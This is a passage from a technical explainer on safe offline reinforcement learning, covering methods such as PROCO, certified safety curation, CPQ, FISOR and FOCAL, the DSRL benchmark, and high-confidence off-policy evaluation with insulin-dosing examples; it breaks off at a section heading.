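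Xue and colleagues then check that the program flags all of 100 known unsafe records, set aside for this purpose, and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it does not, they send the language model the percentages and ask again, up to ten times. On one navigation task, the first program used a distance of 0.3 m from hazards and flagged only 2 per cent of the safe records. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40 per cent, and the final version used 0.45 m.

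PROCO also trains a group of models to predict the next state from the current state and action. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the policy's actions with some random noise and keeps the simulated runs that the program labels unsafe. It uses these runs and the relabelled records to train an estimate of which states are feasible. The simulations are one step long because prediction errors accumulate. With five steps, the average normalised cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41. The stricter rule compensates for the short simulations because a wider unsafe zone takes fewer steps to reach.

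Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline algorithms and trained each on the violation-free data:

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit, of 17 | Average normalised cost | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |

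Cost fell sharply, but so did reward, and on several tasks the policies earned almost none. PROCO aims for no violations, but the test allowed a cost of 10 per episode, so a normalised cost of 0.60 means about six unsafe steps. Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO never changes a recorded state's rating from infeasible to feasible, however poor the learned model is. The proof does not cover the resulting policy, which can become less safe. On Walker2d, for example, adding PROCO raised LSPC's normalised cost from 0 to 2.08.

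The test data may also have been easier to learn from than real violation-free records. Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe records from data that contained many, but the states just before each violation remained. Records from a cautious operator may not include those states, in which case the learned model would have to extrapolate to them. The method also fails if the constraint depends on something that was not recorded.

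### Certifying a selection of the records

When the data contain many violations, the engineer can select the safer episodes and train on those. Certified safety curation, Haroon and Fleming's method, does this without a cost for every step and tests whether the selection is clean enough:

1. A labeller compares pairs of 30-step clips and picks the safer clip in each. From 1,000 pairs, a neural network learns a score V(s) for each state. The probability that clip A is safer than clip B is modelled as 1/(1 + exp(ΣV_B − ΣV_A)), where each sum runs over the states in one clip.
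2. Each whole episode receives the average score of its states.
3. The labeller takes 200 episodes at random from the full dataset and answers yes or no for each: did its total cost exceed the limit?
4. A statistical test uses those labels to check the top-scoring 15 per cent of episodes. If they pass, it checks the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 70 per cent, stopping at the first failure.
5. The procedure certifies the last selection that passed. If even the top 15 per cent failed, it refuses and returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified. In both cases, behaviour cloning then trains a policy on the selection.

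Haroon and Fleming set the certificate's α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe episodes in the selection, to 0.25 and its δ to 0.1. They prove that the probability of certifying a selection with more than 25 per cent unsafe episodes is at most δ, or 10 per cent. Testing several thresholds does not raise this limit, because a false certificate is possible only if the first selection that is too unsafe passes its test, which happens at most 10 per cent of the time.

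The proof holds even if the scores are poor. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30 per cent of the clip comparisons, the rate of false certificates stayed at or below 10 per cent. However, the 200 yes-or-no labels must be correct. In the experiments, the benchmark's own cost function supplied every label, so the results do not show how well human labellers would do.

The 10 per cent is also not the probability that a particular certificate is wrong. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the top-scoring episodes were too unsafe to certify. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of labels thousands of times, fewer than 1 per cent of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. On a navigation task, 65 per cent of draws produced a certificate, and 7 per cent of those certificates were false. Dividing δ by the share of draws that produce a certificate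 gives an upper bound on the probability that a certificate is false. For the navigation task, this bound is 0.1/0.65, or 15 per cent.

### What 200 labels can establish

The test rests on the same reasoning as the bound on a policy's violation rate after a run of clean episodes. If m of the labelled episodes fall within a selection and all of them are safe, the selection passes when (1 − α)^m is at most δ, provided that the dataset is much larger than the sample. With δ = 0.1, this requires:

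m ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − α)

The test needs nine clean labels to support the claim "at most 25 per cent unsafe", because eight give 0.75⁸ = 0.1001, just above the threshold of 0.1. For "at most 1 per cent unsafe", it needs 230 clean labels.

The top 15 per cent of episodes contain only about 30 of the 200 labels. Even if all 30 are safe, the lowest α that passes is 1 − 0.1^(1/30), or about 7 per cent. The procedure has to pass this group before it tries a wider selection, so 200 labels cannot certify a much lower α. A 1 per cent target would take about 1,500 labels in total, with all 230 in the top group safe. When α is 25 per cent, the top group can pass with up to four unsafe episodes in 30.

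Because Haroon and Fleming's datasets were small, their exact test needed slightly fewer labels than this approximation suggests. Their results are still consistent with the arithmetic, since almost no task obtained a certificate at 10 per cent and none did at 5 per cent.

### From a certified training set to a policy

At 25 per cent, the procedure certified selections on four of the fifteen tasks. The trained policies kept their average cost within the limit on twelve tasks, eight of which had no certificate. One reason is that the yes-or-no label counts an episode with a cost of 26 against a limit of 25 as fully unsafe, although copying it may do little harm.

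The certificate covers only the training set, not the policy trained on it. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. Even policies trained only on truly safe episodes broke the limit on three of the fifteen tasks. A policy that copies the episodes imperfectly can reach states that none of them contain. To bound the expected cost of the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming had to run each one for 2,000 new episodes, which in a hospital would mean a clinical trial. They could then certify the policies for ten of the fifteen tasks.

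Still, cleaner data helped. One existing offline algorithm exceeded the limit by nearly 50 per cent on two navigation tasks when it trained on all the records, but stayed within it in all 36 runs over the four certified tasks when it trained on certified selections. With α loosened to 40 per cent, it exceeded the limit again on at least one selection for every navigation task.

The clip comparisons contributed less. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone produced safe policies on eleven tasks, compared with twelve for the full method. But labels used for training can't be reused to certify the result, so the engineer would need new ones.

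### Why a refusal is useful

On two of the fifteen tasks, even policies trained only on the safe episodes broke the limit, and the procedure never certified a selection. An ordinary training algorithm would have produced a policy from the same data without any warning.

Refusing to certify a selection can also prevent a harmful next step. After certifying a selection, Haroon and Fleming sometimes keep only the half with the highest reward. When they tried this on an uncertified selection for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the average cost rose to 82 against a limit of 20. The procedure had instead returned a cautious selection, which gave a policy with a cost of 3.

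A refusal can mean either that the data are unusable or that there are too few labels. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a clean enough selection existed, but 200 labels produced a certificate in only about a quarter of draws, and about 500 would have been needed for an even chance. On six of the fourteen tasks in this analysis, no selection was clean enough, so more labels would not have helped. The labels already collected give a rough estimate of how clean the top-scoring episodes are, which the engineer can use to decide whether to collect more labels or different data.

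## Training a policy offline under a cost limit

Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions, so it rarely does much better than the people or controllers that produced them. To do better, an algorithm has to estimate the outcome of each possible action. These estimates are least reliable for out-of-distribution actions, and the main training methods differ mostly in how they handle those actions.

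### Why unfamiliar actions look too good

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The neural network that makes these estimates is the *critic*. For each record, with reward r and next state s′, training moves the critic's estimate towards this target:

r + γ × (max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

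The reward and the next state come from the records, but the maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. Suppose ten unrecorded doses are available in the next state, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the maximum selects the highest of the ten, which averages 1.54. The update then passes this error back to the earlier state. If the same error occurs in every later state, the errors add up to 1.54/(1 − γ), or 154 when γ is 0.99.

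During live training, the policy would try the overrated dose, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) note in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training cannot collect the data for this correction.

An algorithm that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to select actions whose cost it has underestimated, whereas its errors in estimating reward tend to be overestimates. A dose that does not appear in the data can therefore look both more rewarding and less harmful than it is.

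Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a biased cost estimate does more damage than a biased reward estimate. If every reward estimate is 10 too high, the ranking of policies stays the same. A cost estimate, however, has to stand comparison with a fixed limit. With a limit of 25, an estimate that is 10 too low lets through a policy whose true cost is 35. An estimate that is 10 too high rejects a policy whose true cost is 16, which wastes some reward but harms nobody. (Uneven errors in reward, like those of the ten doses, do change the ranking, so reward estimates need care too.)

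### Adjusting the price of cost during training

One popular approach charges the policy a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusts the price during training. It uses the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

The algorithm updates the policy to increase L and the penalty weight λ to decrease it. This weight therefore rises when the estimated cost is above the limit b and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is below it. The designer sets b, and the algorithm searches for λ, which the designer would have to guess if the penalty were fixed.

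Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, brought this idea to offline data. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It learns a policy from the records that maximises reward minus λ times cost, using updates like the one above.
2. It estimates the policy's total cost from the same records. This update replaces the best next action with the action that the policy would take.
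3. It raises or lowers λ according to that estimate.

The algorithm stops when a policy trained at the average price could barely improve on the policies found so far. It then returns a mixture of all those policies, with one picked at random for each run. The best solution within a limit may require this random choice, as in the earlier example of the aggressive and cautious doses.

Both learning steps rely on critics, so errors in the critics also distort λ. If the estimated cost is 10 too low and the limit is 25, λ stops rising once the true cost has fallen to 35. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 2019 method failed to learn a good policy on any of three simulated robots. They attribute this to errors on out-of-distribution actions. They had adapted the method to continuous actions, which Le and colleagues did not design it to handle.

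Later methods combined the Lagrange multiplier on cost with an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the data. BCQ-Lag, for example, considers only actions that resemble recorded ones, with small changes. Xu and colleagues object that staying close to the data can conflict with the cost limit when the data contain violations. They also tested a version with one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. The two multipliers rose in turn, which left the reward with little influence on the policy.

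*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, which simplifies the search for the penalty weight on cost by replacing the continuous range with five fixed values up to 5. After every ten training updates, a bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated choices among a few options, selects the next weight. It favours the weight at which the current policy scores worst, which is a high one if the policy is over its cost limit and a low one if it is under. The bandit needs only a noisy score of the policy, so O3SRL omits the separate cost evaluation in step 2.

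Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the best solution as the amount of data, the number of rounds and the number of candidate penalty weights grow. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which trains only briefly in each round and keeps the last policy instead of the average.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' own method, constraints penalized Q-learning or CPQ, deliberately overestimates the cost of out-of-distribution actions. To find these actions, it trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the records. This network compresses each action into a short numerical code and reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Familiar actions have codes close to a standard bell curve, so a code far from it marks an action as unfamiliar. Training then has three parts:

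1. The cost critic learns from the records as usual, but an extra term pushes its estimates for unfamiliar actions above the cost limit.
2. The reward critic counts future reward only if the next action has an estimated cost within the limit. Otherwise it counts the future as worth 0.
3. The policy maximises estimated reward, and any action over the limit again counts as 0.

Counting an unsafe action as 0 penalizes it only if rewards are positive, as Xu and colleagues assume. The artificial pancreas's insulin reward is never above 0, so an unsafe dose counted as 0 would look at least as good as any safe one. An engineer would first have to add a constant to every reward to make them all positive.

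For the three simulated robots, half the data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with a higher reward. CPQ kept the motors' total torque within its limit and got a higher reward than the alternatives. However, Xu and colleagues report that raising the cost of unfamiliar actions also raises the estimated cost of familiar actions that resemble them, and that the detector sometimes flags familiar actions as unfamiliar. Their proof covers only unfamiliar actions in recorded states, but a running policy can reach states that are not in the data.

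COptiDICE (2022) estimates how much more or less often the new policy would produce each recorded state and action than the behaviour policy did. This is the coverage ratio from the earlier data checks, used here as a weight w. Averaging w × cost and w × reward over the records gives the new policy's expected cost and reward per step. Training looks for weights that raise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit.

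*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents LSPC, a method that restricts the policy to actions similar to safe recorded ones. LSPC trains an autoencoder to reconstruct recorded actions, giving more weight to those with low estimated costs. Most of the autoencoder's codes near the centre of the bell curve then produce fairly safe actions. A second network learns which of these codes bring high reward. The cost critic learns only from recorded actions, because taking a minimum over unrecorded actions would produce estimates that are too low.

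### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

The constrained decision transformer, from Liu and colleagues, does without critics. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the recent states and actions together with two numbers: the reward and the cost that remain until the end of the recorded episode. It learns to predict the recorded action. When the policy runs, the operator supplies a target reward and a target cost, and the controller subtracts what has already occurred. *CORMA* (2026) gives the cost update as:

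C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t

If the target cost is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the network chooses an action typical of recorded episodes with a cost of 6 still to come. The operator can change the target without retraining. Liu and colleagues report that simply adding a target cost to an existing model did little to improve safety, so they also changed the training. For example, their network outputs a range of possible actions instead of a single one.

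Training does not maximize over unrecorded actions, so it avoids the usual source of overestimation. But setting a target does not guarantee that the policy will meet it. If no recorded episode combined a high reward with a low cost, the network has to extrapolate when an operator asks for both.

The network can also learn risky behavior from lucky outcomes. Policy B, from the earlier comparison of constraints, has no cost in 999 episodes out of 1,000, so a network with a target cost of zero would learn to take the same risk.

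Liu and colleagues also propose a quick test of how hard a dataset is, which subtracts the highest reward among episodes at or above the cost limit from the highest reward among episodes within it. If the highest reward is 900 within the limit and 600 at or above it, the difference is 300, and an algorithm that simply maximises reward will probably stay within the limit. If the two rewards are swapped, the difference is −300, and the data are tempting in the sense used earlier. In their experiments, ordinary offline algorithms often met the limit when the difference was large and did worse as it shrank. The test is less useful in very random systems, where a few lucky episodes can determine the result.

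### Learning which states are feasible

All the methods so far limit expected cost. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, instead aim for zero violations. Their method, FISOR, estimates which states are feasible before it trains a policy. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from there.

In feasible states, FISOR imitates recorded actions that keep the system feasible, giving more weight to those that bring high reward. In infeasible states, it gives more weight to actions that reduce the violation. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. When it runs, it proposes 16 actions, and the controller takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard.

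Training in infeasible states proved essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the normalised cost on one navigation task rose from 0.33 to 5.46. A policy without this training has not learned how to recover from an infeasible state.

Keswani and colleagues developed FOCAL, published in November 2026, from the same idea. They object to FISOR's weights, which are exponential functions of estimated values. If the exponent multiplies the estimate by 3, an action that the critic overrates by 1 receives about 20 times its proper weight, and a few such errors can dominate training. FOCAL instead shifts each recorded action in the direction that improves the critic's estimate. They prove that the variation in these updates grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error. When they put exponential weights into FOCAL on two tasks, the cost exceeded the limit at several points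 in training, while the original version stayed below it.

### How FOCAL works, step by step

**Scoring violations.** FOCAL gives a state a violation score h of −1 if its cost is zero and 25 if its cost is positive.

**Training the hazard critic.** The *hazard critic* Q_h(s, a) estimates the worst future score after taking action a in state s. For each record, its target is:

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

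V_h(s′) is the estimated hazard of the next state if the policy acts well from there. With γ = 0.99, a safe state one step before an unavoidable violation has a hazard of −0.01 + 0.99 × 25, or 24.74. A safe state k steps before the violation has a hazard of 26 × 0.99^k − 1, which stays above zero for k up to 324. A perfectly trained critic would therefore detect an unavoidable violation at most 324 steps ahead. If the score for a violation were 1 instead of 25, the limit would be 68 steps.

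**Avoiding unrecorded actions.** FOCAL, like FISOR, learns V_h from recorded actions alone, because taking the minimum hazard over all actions would again underestimate danger. It weights hazards below the current estimate nine times as heavily as those above it. It also trains two hazard critics and uses the higher estimate.

The weighting is cautious. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a hazard of −1 and half have a hazard of 25. V_h is then 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, so the state counts as infeasible even though half the actions are harmless. With these two hazard values, a state counts as infeasible whenever more than about 26 per cent of its recorded actions have a hazard of 25.

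**Splitting the records.** FOCAL sorts each record by the estimated hazard of its state and of its action:

| Hazard of state | Hazard of action | Effect on the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or less | 0 or less | Imitates the action and moves it towards higher estimated reward |
| Above 0 | Above 0 | Imitates the action and moves it towards lower estimated hazard |
| 0 or less | Above 0 | None, because the action is unsafe in a feasible state |
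| Above 0 | 0 or less | None, because the estimates conflict |

FOCAL never combines the two objectives in a single record, so it needs no weight λ to trade reward against hazard. But in a state like the one with a hazard of 1.6, the last rule discards the harmless actions, so the policy learns only from the dangerous ones. Keswani and colleagues checked this rule on one task, where it applied to fewer than 5 per cent of records and removing the rule made little difference.

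In feasible states, optimizing for reward can also make a safe action unsafe. Keswani and colleagues bound the size of this effect, but their bound applies to the target actions used in training, and the trained policy may take different ones.

**Choosing among 16 actions.** The policy is an autoencoder like those in CPQ and LSPC, and it turns random codes into 16 candidate actions in each state. The codes vary widely when V_h is −1 or less and stay closer to the centre as V_h approaches zero, which makes the actions more typical of the training data. The controller discards every candidate with an estimated hazard above zero and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated hazard.

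Both parts of this step helped in the tests. On a hopping robot, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 cut the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83. On a car navigation task, the policy exceeded the cost limit with each of three fixed ranges of codes and met it only when the range depended on the hazard.

This selection works only as well as the hazard critic. Keswani and colleagues checked the critic on three tasks where violations occurred. At steps with a violation then or later in the episode, the critic had rated 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the chosen actions as safe. It also rejected 22 to 32 per cent of the actions at steps with no later violation. The researchers state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in every state.

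### The DSRL benchmark

Most recent comparisons use DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks in three simulators. Safety-Gymnasium has robots that must avoid hazards or obey a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym has similar but shorter tasks, and MetaDrive has cars that must reach a destination without leaving the road or hitting other vehicles.

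To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained many policies, each under a different cost limit, by trial and error in the simulators. They then removed near-duplicate episodes so that the data would cover a wide range of rewards and costs. Records from a plant with one careful operator would cover a much narrower range.

Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 of the tasks, with a cost limit of 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two simulators. A normalised cost above 1 breaks the limit. A normalised reward of 0 equals the worst recorded episode, and 1 equals the best. The table gives the averages:

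| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 |
| CPQ | 0.05, 11.51 | 0.32, 5.28 | −0.06, 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32, 6.96 | 0.55, 7.64 | 0.63, 10.26 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
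| LSPC | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

Only FISOR and FOCAL kept their average cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. BCQ-Lag did worse than plain imitation in Safety-Gymnasium, where its cost on one running task was 57 times the limit. CPQ far exceeded the limit in two simulators. In MetaDrive, it stayed within the limit but earned less reward than the worst recorded episode. Liu and colleagues had already found that methods with cost critics were sometimes too risky and sometimes too cautious, which they attribute to errors in the cost estimates.

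In Safety-Gymnasium, FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR, 0.47 against 0.33, at the same average cost. More than half of that gain came from one task, the hopping robot, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. The gain in Bullet-Safety-Gym was spread more evenly across tasks, with FOCAL ahead on seven of the eight.

In MetaDrive, FOCAL earned no more reward than FISOR, and its cost was nearly three times as high. At a limit of 5, FOCAL's normalised cost of 0.70 means 3.5 units of cost per drive, compared with 1.25 for FISOR. One possible reason is how each method chooses among the 16 candidates. FISOR takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard, whereas FOCAL takes the most rewarding one that passes the hazard test, so FOCAL depends more on the critic being right near the boundary.

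### What "safe" means in these results

A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is within the limit over three training runs, with 20 simulated episodes for each trained policy. This average can be within the limit even if one policy exceeds it. On a navigation task called CarGoal2, FOCAL's normalised cost was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures are possible only if one policy had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two were close to zero. An operator who trained FOCAL only once might have ended up with the policy whose cost was nearly twice the limit.

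The same reasoning applies to other tasks. The largest of any three numbers is at least 0.577 standard deviations above their mean, so on four of the 26 tasks at least one FOCAL run broke the limit, and on two tasks at least one FISOR run did. On a drone task, O3SRL had a mean cost of 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, which means that one policy had a cost of about 2 and the other two had none.

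Repeating an experiment can also change whether a method meets the limit. Chemingui and colleagues ran FISOR on eight of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, also with a limit of 5, three training runs and 20 episodes each. FISOR exceeded the limit on two of them, with normalized costs of 1.28 and 2.52, where Keswani and colleagues list 0.00 and 0.55. The lower figures are identical to the ones Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not a second confirmation. O3SRL met the limit on all eight tasks, but its developers ran that comparison.

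Whether a method appears safe also depends on the cost limit. On the CarGoal1 task, plain imitation had a normalised cost of 0.33 in Liu and colleagues' original tests, which averaged over three limits, but 1.54 under the later limit of 10. Liu and colleagues also found that imitating only the episodes within the limit was safe on most tasks, but this method failed on seven of eight tasks under Chemingui and colleagues' limit of 5.

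Even a cost of zero is limited evidence that a policy is safe. FOCAL recorded no cost on ten of the 26 tasks. For each of those policies, 20 episodes without a violation show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that violations occur in at most 14 per cent of episodes. An accident like policy B's, with a probability of one in 1,000 per episode, would have a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the test.

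Developers also use the simulators to choose their methods' settings. Keswani and colleagues tested policies with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates on five tasks and chose 16, and Chemingui and colleagues chose to use five prices in a similar way. A hospital or plant with only old records cannot run such trials, so it would have to choose these settings, and the final policy, from estimates.

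## Estimating from old data whether a new policy is safe to use

A hospital that has only old records must estimate a new policy's performance from data produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. This is *off-policy evaluation*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes it as easier than training, because the records need to cover only the states and actions that one candidate policy would produce. A single estimate can be high by luck, so the hospital also needs an interval around it. A narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value supports deployment, while a wide one means the data are not enough to decide.

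### Reweighting recorded episodes

Suppose an old insulin controller chose between a small and a large dose by tossing a fair coin, and a new policy would choose the large dose 75 per cent of the time. *Importance sampling* corrects for the difference by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would produce more often. The record of one episode is a *trajectory*, and its weight is a product with one ratio per step:

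w = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, μ(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and T is the number of steps. If R_i is the total reward of trajectory i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate of the new policy's expected reward is:

(1/n) × Σ w_i R_i

In the example, each large dose multiplies the weight by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each small dose multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Suppose an episode has only one dose, and the reward is 1 after a large dose and 0 after a small one. About half the trajectories contain a large dose, so the estimate is about 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the new policy's expected reward. The calculation needs no model of the patient. The estimate is correct on average for episodes of any length if the engineer knows μ and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action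 that the new policy would take.

Real records often meet neither condition. Clinicians do not write down the probability with which they chose each dose, so the engineer has to estimate it, and a factor missing from the records, such as an upcoming meal, can bias the result. A conventional controller usually has no randomness. Suppose such a controller produced the records, and the new policy has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same action at each of 20 steps. Every trajectory then has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so the estimate cannot exceed 0.12 even if every recorded episode had a perfect score of 1.

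### Why long episodes defeat a simple bound

Hoeffding's inequality turns an average into a lower bound. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, teaches it as a starting point for high-confidence evaluation. If every weighted reward w_i R_i lies between 0 and W, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true expected reward ≥ average − W × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If the new policy is identical to the old one, every weight is 1, so W is 1. With n = 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so an average reward of 0.80 supports the claim that the expected reward is at least 0.76.

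If each episode instead has 20 doses, with the same coin-tossing controller and new policy, the largest possible weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, and the margin grows to about 129. The lower bound is then about −128, which is uninformative because the quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. Recovering the old margin would take about 11 billion trajectories.

Part of the problem is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible weight, which only about one trajectory in a million would have. But the data also provide little information about the new policy. The average weight is 1, while a trajectory with ten large and ten small doses has a weight of only 0.056, so a few trajectories with much larger weights dominate the estimate. By the effective-sample-size formula used earlier to check coverage, 1,000 trajectories provide about as much information as 12 collected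 under the new policy.

### Tighter bounds

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a bound that copes better with rare, large weights. They replace each weighted reward by Y_i, which is w_i R_i or a ceiling c, whichever is smaller. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also valid for the true one. With s² for the sample variance of the clipped values, the bound is:

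average of Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n)

Suppose every recorded episode of 20 doses had a reward of 1, so the new policy's true value is also 1. With c = 10, clipping lowers the average to about 0.59, and the other two terms subtract 0.09 and 0.14, giving a bound of about 0.36. This is far below the true value but, unlike −128, it provides some information.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses c without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues set aside 5% of the trajectories for choosing c.

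Checking a cost limit requires an upper bound on the expected cost, but clipping would underestimate that cost by reducing the contribution of rare, heavily weighted accidents. The engineer can instead scale the total cost C to lie between 0 and 1 and find a lower bound L on the expected value of 1 − C. The expected scaled cost is then at most 1 − L. This method counts actions that never appear in the records as fully harmful, whereas averaging the weighted costs directly would count them as harmless.

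Two approximate methods give tighter bounds. A t-test assumes that the average has a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, here 2,000, and measures how much their averages vary. Thomas and colleagues compared both with the clipped bound on artificial data with occasional large values, repeating the comparison 100,000 times with an allowed error rate of 5 per cent. The clipped bound was never wrong, so it was much too cautious. The bootstrap was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and the t-test approached that rate as the samples grew.

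Those large values were not very rare, however. Policy B from the earlier comparison of constraints has an accident in one episode out of 1,000. Its records from 1,000 episodes have a 37 per cent chance of containing no accident. All the outcomes are then the same, so the t-test and the bootstrap both estimate the accident rate as zero, with no margin of error. The clipped bound puts it at no more than 0.86 per cent, which is loose but correct. For severe harms, this seems a strong reason to accept the cautious bound.

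### Testing a candidate on data held back

An engineer who calculates a bound for many policies and picks the best one has a new problem. With two unsafe policies, each with a probability δ of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ, and a training algorithm compares thousands. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing only one policy on data that played no part in choosing it:

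1. They put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. On the training set, they search for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those likely to pass the test.
3. They calculate that policy's lower bound once, on the test set.
4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, a minimum reward set by the user, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

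The probability that the algorithm returns a policy worse than ρ₋ is at most δ. As with Haroon and Fleming's certificates for training data, the probability that a returned policy is below ρ₋ can be higher than δ if the algorithm usually refuses to return one.

The search in step 2 can use less reliable estimates, because a poor candidate should fail the test. Thomas and colleagues divide the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by n. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that this adds bias but can greatly reduce variance. When data are scarce, Thomas and colleagues also restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action 40 per cent of the time, a half-and-half mixture will take it between 20 and 70 per cent of the time. This restriction keeps the weights small and limits overfitting.

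On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the clipped-bound version found an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with the mixtures. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50. Across all versions, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the policies declared safe were worse than the minimum, while the allowed rate was 5 per cent. No such errors occurred on a small grid or on a marketing task built from a large company's data.

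The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past. If patients or equipment change after the records end, it is only approximate.

The guarantee also weakens as the policy is updated repeatedly. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one bad policy over any number of updates was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k updates. With δ = 0.05 and monthly updates, the bound reaches 60 per cent after a year. To keep it at 5 per cent for the whole year, an operator can set δ to 0.05/12 for each update. This increases the two subtracted terms by 67 and 29 per cent, a modest increase because they depend on δ only through its logarithm.

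### Letting the user define the harm

The 2015 method protects a single number, the expected reward. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended it to any harm that a user can measure. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy θ behaves unacceptably, and the designer has to build an algorithm a that satisfies:

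P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the dataset, and a(D) is what the algorithm returns when given D. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, or *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on an approximation such as the t-test. The requirement applies to the algorithm, so the user does not need to know in advance which policies are harmful.

They demonstrated a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated the insulin dose before a meal, and g was the increase in low blood sugar compared with the old policy. An ordinary algorithm whose reward already penalized low blood sugar often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve the policy with one to five months of data.

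The algorithm needed so little data partly because of how the data were collected. The old calculator's settings varied at random from day to day, and each new policy was a different distribution over those settings. Each day therefore needs only one ratio, for the settings used that day, however many doses it includes. This avoids the long product that caused the problem in the 20-dose example, but it requires someone to vary the settings deliberately while collecting the data. The algorithm also considered only a few candidates, so it could test them all on the same data by dividing δ among them, without holding any data back.

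### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

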